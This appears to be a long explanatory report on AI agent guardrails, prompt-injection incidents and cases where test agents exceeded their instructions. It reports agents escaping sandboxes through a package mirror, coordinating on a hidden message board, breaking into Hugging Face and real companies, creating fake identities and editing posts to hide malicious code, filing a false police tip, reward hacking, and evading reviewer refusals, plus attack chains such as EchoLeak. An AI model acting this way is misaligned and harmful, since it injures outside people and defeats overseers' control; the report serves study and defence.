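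Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with 128 requests whose scope or risk was deliberately unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say their results differ from Anthropic's 17% because the tasks were different. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly with attacks supplied by the safety company Apollo Research. This reduced the classifier's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

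The table applies these rates to the invented example, and the results depend heavily on them. The 84% cut in prompts would leave 16 a day, which are assumed to include all the harmful requests.

| Arrangement (invented example) | Harmful actions that go ahead per year, out of 36.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts a day, user reads ten | 33 |
| 16 prompts a day, user still reads ten | 14 |
| 16 prompts a day, user reads one in ten | 33 |
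| Classifier decides and misses 11% | 4 |
| Classifier decides and misses 81% | 30 |

A classifier that faced mostly ambiguous requests would thus do about as badly as the inattentive user. Most ordinary work is probably closer to Anthropic's tests, but vague requests are common, and the person who made the request is the one who knows what it meant.

Agents may also try to evade the model that supervises them. OpenAI tested what its models do after Auto-review refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

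Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had few attacks left to stop, and the result is mostly evidence about the models.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation. In his example, a software package's instructions tell an agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and steals whatever data it can reach. The command looks harmless, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch it. Most people clicking through prompts would presumably miss it too, although careful reviewers sometimes stop such attacks, as one project maintainer did by refusing an agent's malicious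 code. Willison still prefers to limit what an agent can reach.

Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

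## Attacks on deployed agents and on the open web

Public evidence of how often people hijack real agents comes from reports of individual cases and searches for malicious text on the web, because tests and user studies can't measure this. Most of the case reports describe demonstrations in which security researchers attack a product under controlled conditions, tell its maker, and publish later. Criminals have attacked agents too, though the best-documented cases mostly didn't involve hidden text in an email or web page.

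### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot a work question that made it retrieve the email along with internal documents. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

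Copilot had several guardrails. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how each of them failed:

- Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because its instructions read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient.
- Copilot couldn't send email, but it could put links and images in its answers, and loading an image sends a request to the image's address.
- A filter was supposed to remove outside links from the answers, but it didn't recognize every way of writing one.
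- The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other sites.

Trail of Bits got past a list of approved domains in a similar way. In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data without a tool for sending mail, which also supports Willison's decision to count any way for data to leave the system in his trifecta.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and it reported no known attacks on them. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but the only known attackers were the researchers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review that grades incidents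 by the strength of the evidence, therefore treats EchoLeak as a demonstration.

The review puts ShadowLeak in the same class. This flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to write reports, affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker, and did so every time in repeated tests. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it.

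### Comet and other agentic browsers

In March 2026 Zenity Labs (2026) disclosed a family of flaws in agentic browsers, which it named PleaseFix. Its main example was Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. A malicious calendar invitation could hijack Comet's agent and make it read files on the user's computer. If the user had installed and unlocked the browser extension for 1Password, a password manager, the attacker could take over the user's 1Password account.

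The agent had far more access than it needed to handle an invitation, so Perplexity's main repair was to add "hard boundaries" that block it from local files, according to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*. The repair took more than one attempt, as researchers got around a fix in January 2026, according to *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* from the news aggregator Particle.news.

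Zenity confirmed in February that its attacks no longer worked, but The Decoder reported that the default configuration remained exposed. The statements probably differ because some password protections were optional. For example, users had to turn on the setting that requires their approval before 1Password fills in a password.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity showed that ordinary content could take over five browser agents, Notebookcheck reported: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. Some of the companies declined to patch, according to Callahan at Forkast. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that confirmations did not reliably stop every attack and that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

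Companies also responded differently to BioShocking, a technique the security firm LayerX disclosed in July. In controlled tests, it made six AI browsers copy users' credentials and send them to an attacker. OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller companies didn't reply, according to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*.

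### Four disclosures in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four other pieces of research that appeared within about ten days that month.

The best-documented attack is on Claude for Chrome. Manifold Security found that another browser extension that could run scripts on Anthropic's claude.ai site could also start some of Claude for Chrome's tasks without the user. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. Claude for Chrome responded to a click without checking whether a person or a script had made it.

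By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" got no prompt. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the approval step and 9.6 without it. The approval step may protect users less than this difference suggests, because Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. However, an unexpected request to read Gmail is easier to notice than a bad command in the middle of a coding session.

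Training the model to resist injections wouldn't help, because the attacker can only choose among nine prompts that Anthropic wrote and can't write their own. Anthropic had imposed that limit in May after an earlier flaw, and it was an improvement, since outside callers could previously send any prompt.

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report within a day and then closed it, because it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of the earlier flaw. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the July 7 version and found that the check was still missing. Neither Manifold nor The Hacker News reported any victims.

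Another team planted instructions in an agent's memory by email. Memory lets an agent keep notes between sessions, so a planted note can take effect long after the email arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a separate experiment in which one model stored an attacker's false memories up to 99.8% of the time. When assistants later retrieved such memories, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests. The whole attack succeeded less often, and its success rate depended heavily on the model and the memory software. The review found no destructive attack of this kind on a production service.

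Research by the security firm Semgrep dealt with a poisoned open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and alter. If someone has tampered with the model itself, a filter on incoming text may find nothing suspicious. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no confirmed public case of a released model with harmful behavior trained into it. It cites about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but the danger came from ordinary malicious code packaged with them.

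The last of the four, by the firm PromptArmor, looked at changes to connectors. After a user approves a connector, its operator can change its tools or their descriptions, so the model may read a description that nobody has approved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends asking for approval again after any such change.

The table shows how long companies took to repair the flaws with known dates.

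| Flaw | Reported to the company | Fixed | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | January 2025 | May 2025 | None |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | None |
| Comet (Perplexity) | October 22, 2025 | By February 13, 2026, partly through optional settings | None reported |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | May 21, 2026 | Not by July 14, 2026 | None reported |

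Perplexity took 114 days to fix its flaw, and Anthropic's had been open for 54 days when The Hacker News checked. Anyone else who found either flaw in that time could have exploited it.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud turned out to be sending instructions to its customers' agents. A developer had an agent query his account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries returned errors and a long English text addressed to the agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text contained requests for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and available tools.

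An agent that runs commands on a developer's machine can usually look up most of this. The developer sent nothing, and there's no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data.

The company said on December 2 that the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. This explanation doesn't quite fit, because the developer could also get the text with a single request, although his earlier heavy use may have flagged his account. The evidence comes from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce it, but the company has confirmed that it returned the text.

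This case is a problem for guardrails that sort text by source. The response carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so a check on its origin would have accepted it. Meta's Rule of Two lets developers treat some inputs as trustworthy, and a customer would probably have counted their cloud provider among them.

### Attacks by criminals and other outsiders

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers attacks that weren't done for research. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to insert an instruction into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the instruction to users in an official update, but a syntax error, rather than a guardrail in the agent, kept it from running. Amazon then revoked the token and released a clean version.

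In August 2025, malware in packages of Nx, a tool for software developers, collected victims' credentials and published them through the victims' own accounts. The malware also looked for installed coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and tried to start them with their permission checks turned off so that they would help find sensitive files without asking the user for confirmation. It isn't clear how much the agents added, since the malware was already searching the computers by itself.

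Attackers also publish malicious add-ons. One study examined 98,380 public "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and confirmed that 157 (about 0.16%) were malicious. Some stole data and others hijacked the agent. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true share could be higher, because the researchers ran and reviewed only the skills an initial scan had flagged.

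In all these cases the attacker got in through software that the victim had installed or could install. Defenses such as CaMeL depend on the surrounding software being trustworthy, so they offer little protection here. Limiting what the whole machine can access would help more.

### Google's search of the public web

An attacker who wants to reach browsing agents can simply put instructions on a web page and wait. To find out how many people do this, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages each month, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. The search had three steps:

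1. Software looked for phrases common in known injections, such as "if you are an AI".
2. Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged on the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

The later steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles and research papers about prompt injection. Most of the remaining injections had aims other than theft. Some were pranks that told an assistant to change its tone. Others asked assistants to add context to a summary, promoted the website's business over competitors, or told agents to stay away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finished loading.

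Google found a small number of prompt injections meant to steal data, and the example it published was an experiment by a website's author. Some pages contained instructions for agents to delete the files on the user's machine, but Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, the category would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google gave no totals, and if the counts were small, such as a rise from 25 pages to 33, the growth could easily be chance. The monthly archives also vary in size, and Google didn't say whether it had adjusted for that.

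Other firms found more direct attempts to make money. Forcepoint reported ten injections on live sites in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. In July, Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). Neither firm's finding shows what share of sites carry such text.

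### Tools for sale

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that the security firm Proofpoint had found criminals developing tools to target agents. Proofpoint had watched sellers advertise and refine injection tools on underground forums. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

An advertisement for a tool shows that the seller expects buyers, but not that the tool works. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against such attacks. But it reported that attackers still rely mainly on established methods that target people, because those remain effective, which suggests it wasn't only trying to frighten its customers.

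### Missing cases

The published flaws are a poor sample of the flaws that exist. Researchers choose which products to examine, and they probably focus on well-known products from large companies. They also rarely publish failed attacks, so a long list of successful demonstrations is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed.

Companies decide which reported flaws to make public. A researcher named Guan got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to leak access keys, according to daily.dev. Anthropic paid him a $100 reward, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, but none of them published an advisory or requested a CVE number, so people using older versions had no warning. The Claude for Chrome flaws had no CVE number in July either. A count of agent vulnerabilities in the public catalogue would miss all of these flaws.

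Successful thefts may also leave no trace that the victim can see. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft could search its own records for signs of exploitation, but outsiders can't check how thorough that search was. "No known exploitation" is therefore weaker evidence that no attack succeeded when the attack hijacks an agent than when it uses ransomware, because a ransomware criminal has to contact the victim to get paid.

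A web scan counts attempted attacks, whether or not any agent read the page or followed the injected instructions. Google's scan also left out most social media, pages behind a login, and email, which carried the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak attacks. Because the scan started by looking for familiar phrases, it was much better at finding crude injections than careful ones. That first step might well have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. So the low sophistication that Google observed is partly a result of how it searched.

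A site can also show agents different text than it shows a crawler. Alibaba Cloud's message appeared only when a request carried the exact identifier of the company's tool.

### Low risk or an early stage

The case for low risk is that, after several years of warnings, there are many demonstrated attacks but few known victims. Detailed descriptions of working attacks have been public since at least 2025, but Google found hardly anyone copying them on the web. Criminals still make money by deceiving people rather than agents. Newer models also resist most of the attacks in fixed test sets, and some products add protection for the most profitable targets. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, won't pay without a face or fingerprint scan.

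Google favored the other reading, arguing that attacks were becoming more rewarding and easier to carry out. Agents used to be unreliable at carrying out malicious actions, so attackers gained little from hijacking one. Agents can now do more, and attackers can use AI to automate their own work. Google expected attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, and the payment scams and commercial tools that appeared over the following months are consistent with that.

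An attack can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose an attacker pays $150 a month for a tool, which is a real figure, and take two invented ones: one agent in 1,000 obeys the planted text, and each success brings in $500. The attacker then earns an average of 50 cents for each agent that reads the text, and covers the subscription by reaching 300 agents a month. If the agents can't pay or send data without approval, the return might be close to zero.

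The better explanation for the small number of victims seems to be that these attacks are at an early stage, although the 32% rise is weak evidence for this without totals. Zenity's attacks worked on browsers from five companies, so a lack of vulnerable products can't be the reason. More likely, few agents had valuable access until recently, and older scams still make good money. Neither condition is a guardrail, and the first is already changing as companies connect agents to mailboxes and payments. The companies that run these agents could test this explanation by publishing how many hijackings they find in their logs.

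## Incidents in which models exceeded their instructions

An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real companies or people. Testers had asked the agents to hack practice targets, and nobody had told them to attack anything else. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, by Irregular, a security firm that builds such tests, distinguishes this danger, in which the agent itself is the "threat actor", from hijacking, in which an attacker uses the agent as a tool.

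Researchers who test a model's hacking ability want to measure the most it can do, so they turn off the filters that would normally block such work. With the filters off, the sandbox is the main guardrail.

### What a sandbox isolates

One of a sandbox's two boundaries separates the agent's code from the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes are containers, which give a program its own files and processes but share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let code out, which is why iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says bluntly that "Containers don't contain". A virtual machine has its own kernel, so escaping one is usually harder.

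The other boundary is the network. A tester can give the sandbox no connection, a connection to a few approved addresses, or the open internet. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI chose a middle option and let its sandboxes reach a package mirror, a server inside the company's network that downloads software from public collections and passes it on. The mirror ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. Some sandboxes could also use a web cache, which fetched pages under central rules.

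The mirror itself has internet access, so an agent that can make it fetch something other than a software package can reach the internet too, even though its own connection is still blocked.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to ordinary training tasks in May 2026. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. It tried to get them through the mirror and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the mirror asking for a file it needed: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the mirror as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the mirror, so they didn't need to hack it to do this. By May 26 agents had also used the mirror to reach the internet.

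OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a critical retelling, stresses that these models didn't have "the excuse" of a hacking test when they set up the board. OpenAI's own dates confirm this.

In late June agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, took administrator control of the mirror. By then OpenAI's staff had already had one warning, and they soon had two more:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
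- On June 27 a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after heavy agent activity had crashed the mirror, responders found the administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt the mirror, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.

Agents regained internet access on July 8. They inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them together with flaws in the platform's systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, copied four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing system. They went from the first worker to that level of access in less than 13 hours.

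An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, carried out most of the activity in this incident. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with its filters off. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others read or copied private data.

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On July 19, an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers prompted the company to investigate. Investigators linked the two attacks the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

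### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

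A fourth case turned up in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The four cases went quite differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't find the text on its practice target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that instead. This happened in four separate runs. In the worst one, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account before it lost access.
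- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all security scanners. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.
- **An internal research model** lost its practice target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 others, broke into a real company's system, eventually recognized the company as real, and stopped.
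- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable in January 2026. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. After breaking into an outside system and reading one person's private information, it ran out of its token budget.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It thought the models had reasonably treated what they found as part of a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped on its own.

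Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, revised the company's earlier assessment, which it said had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

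The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results likely signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

They also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output described it as real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet ended the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

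Opus 4.7 instead wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. More proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

The research model's decision to stop now looks more like luck. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

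### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, all with the developers' misuse filters off. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with them, and such an attacker would be online. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

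The most serious actions came mainly from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

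The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed only when general network monitoring showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute ended all the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it called this the clearest example it had seen of unrequested, sustained and potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person. The institute also said that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented a worse result.

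### A false tip to the police

The summer's cases all began with instructions to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder actions, some of which began with more ordinary tasks. Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own fetch tool. Short links complicate guardrails that check addresses because they hide the destination.

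Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company considered these cases much less severe than those of the summer and their real-world impact minimal.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic sells to the public, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on the Philadelphia police department's page. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The tip claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they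 did not prohibit submitting forms.

A false murder tip is arguably destructive, and the model should probably have recognized that. But a ban on submitting any form would have required no interpretation, and OpenAI's 2023 browser had such a limit built in.

The model's tip to the police went to spam, so they never investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

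### Comparing the cases

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases | AISI | The police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was internet access intended? | No, agents got around the block | No, left open by mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse filters | Off | Off | Off | Probably irrelevant to a tip form |
| What the prompt said | A short, generic system prompt | "No internet access", with no limits on where to look | No ban on using the internet this way or on deceiving people | Several bans, but none on forms |
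| What stopped the agent | OpenAI shut the tests down about a week after the break-in | One stopped itself, the others ran out of time, tokens or access | A maintainer refused the code, then AISI ended the runs | Nothing |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later search of transcripts | AISI's security team | Anthropic, in its logs |

The ratio between Anthropic's rate and AISI's means very little. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to 0.004%, and AISI's ten in 122 come to 8.2%, which is almost 2,000 times as high.

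Every AISI run had internet access, whereas Anthropic searched all the runs in which Claude might have obtained it. AISI counted actions outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts, but Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. More than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5, the model that did worst. AISI's runs also weren't independent, since some agents built on what earlier agents had left.

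Anthropic's fourth case came from outside the set of 141,006, so it would also be wrong to add it and report seven in 141,006. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and announced on September 9 that it had found nothing else as severe as the four. It found the police tip 19 days after that announcement. The search was for break-ins, so it was poorly suited to finding a false witness statement. Anthropic may also have left that run out of the search, or passed over it as less serious.

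None of these figures estimates how often an agent oversteps in ordinary use.

### Why the models went too far

The incidents most consistently involve a persistent model with a task it can't complete. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time may explain part of the difference, since agents presumably work longest on the tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

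Two of Anthropic's four cases began when the practice target became unreachable. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. But AISI also saw agents exceed their instructions when they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behavior.

Giving a model a way to end its task seems to help a lot. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty for using it, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times in all.

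Both companies blame reward hacking, as well as persistence, for models breaking rules. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training by a route its developers didn't intend. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received the reward. Training then made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorized messages between agents both increased over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

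To test whether reward hacking can cause attacks like the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed tasks that models could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of the incident, this version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such attacks, though a model trained on a concentrated set of flawed tasks is an extreme case.

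Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. One possible cause is that many training tasks take place in simulated websites and applications, so a model may learn to assume that an environment is fake when it can't tell. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real, which was true in training. However, such excuses became less common as training went on.

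Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release contributed to these incidents. The company trained two versions, one of them with extra tasks meant to teach a model to respect limits and accept failure. It released the version trained without those tasks because employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now says leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

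### Whether shipped guardrails would have prevented the harm

Both companies argue that the guardrails in their products would have caught these agents. In July Anthropic wrote that its released safeguards "would have blocked the behaviors identified". OpenAI makes three similar claims about its own products:

- Its misuse filters would have flagged the work as unsafe.
- The system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding agent, can cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
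- Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested.

The claim is almost certainly true of the filters, but its value is limited because they would have blocked the assignment itself before the model could exceed it. When Anthropic ran its own filters on three of its cases, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompt described a hacking exercise. The filters also flagged more than 40% of the turns when the researchers scored only the model's actions, but most of those actions were hacking too, and a filter for cyberattacks would have no reason to flag the use of a tip form.

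Some outside partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Guardrails that judge single actions give a better test, and the results are mixed. The table shows the share of each model's actions that two of Anthropic's systems would have caught. One of them, the offline monitor, reviews transcripts afterward.

| Case | Auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor would have flagged |
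|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the case, but probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

The 1% is the most worrying figure. The monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted its claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Auto mode does better here, probably because it never sees the agent's explanations, as described earlier, and so can't be persuaded by them.

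Auto mode would have allowed most of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise. If the 7% block rate applies to the whole run of about 1,300 actions, auto mode would still have blocked around 90. It prompts the user after 20 blocks, so the result would then have depended on how carefully the user read the prompts.

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction would be impressive for a guardrail that consists largely of written instructions, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Instructions can also lose their effect as a run continues. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a reminder in the middle of a run may work differently from a standing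 system prompt.

OpenAI also writes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which may well be true. But an alert did reach the responders on June 27, and they identified the right test. No rule required anyone to stop the test, and it kept running.

The July claim was too strong. Shipped guardrails would probably have prevented most of the harm in the hacking tests, mainly by blocking the tests from starting. There is much less evidence that guardrails would stop a model that exceeds its instructions during permitted work.

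### Released models on permitted work

OpenAI's system cards give some idea of how often models exceed their instructions. In the simulated workplaces discussed in connection with confirmations, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in nearly a fifth of cases when it had no written confirmation policy. GPT-6 Astra did so far less often. OpenAI deliberately made these tests confusing, so the rates will be higher than in most offices, but the tests used office tasks and models that were available to customers.

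Anthropic ran two simulations after the summer's incidents. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by breaking the rules. The other used software and data engineering tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action (share of hacking runs) | Tried to leave the sandbox (share of engineering runs) |
|---|---|---|
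| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column shows that this problem also occurs outside hacking tests. It also shows a clear improvement in newer models, except for Mythos 5. Sonnet 4.6, an older and more ordinary model, tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic's commentary treats Mythos 5 as the worst model in both simulations.

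The first column is harder to interpret. Another model simulated the outside world and actively tried to bring out bad behavior. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first written, correctly, that the environment was fake. The column therefore can't show what they would do on a network they believed was real. The models also rank differently in the two columns, so a good score on one kind of overstepping doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

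### What each organization changed

All three organizations tightened their sandboxes. OpenAI removed the package mirror from the research environment where its incident began. Its high-risk tests now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw shouldn't be enough for a model to get out. Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it strengthened their isolation. It also asks outside testers to use a sandbox connected only to the model, and to have the model try to break out under close supervision before the real test starts. AISI still allows internet access where a test needs it, but staff must now justify it each time.

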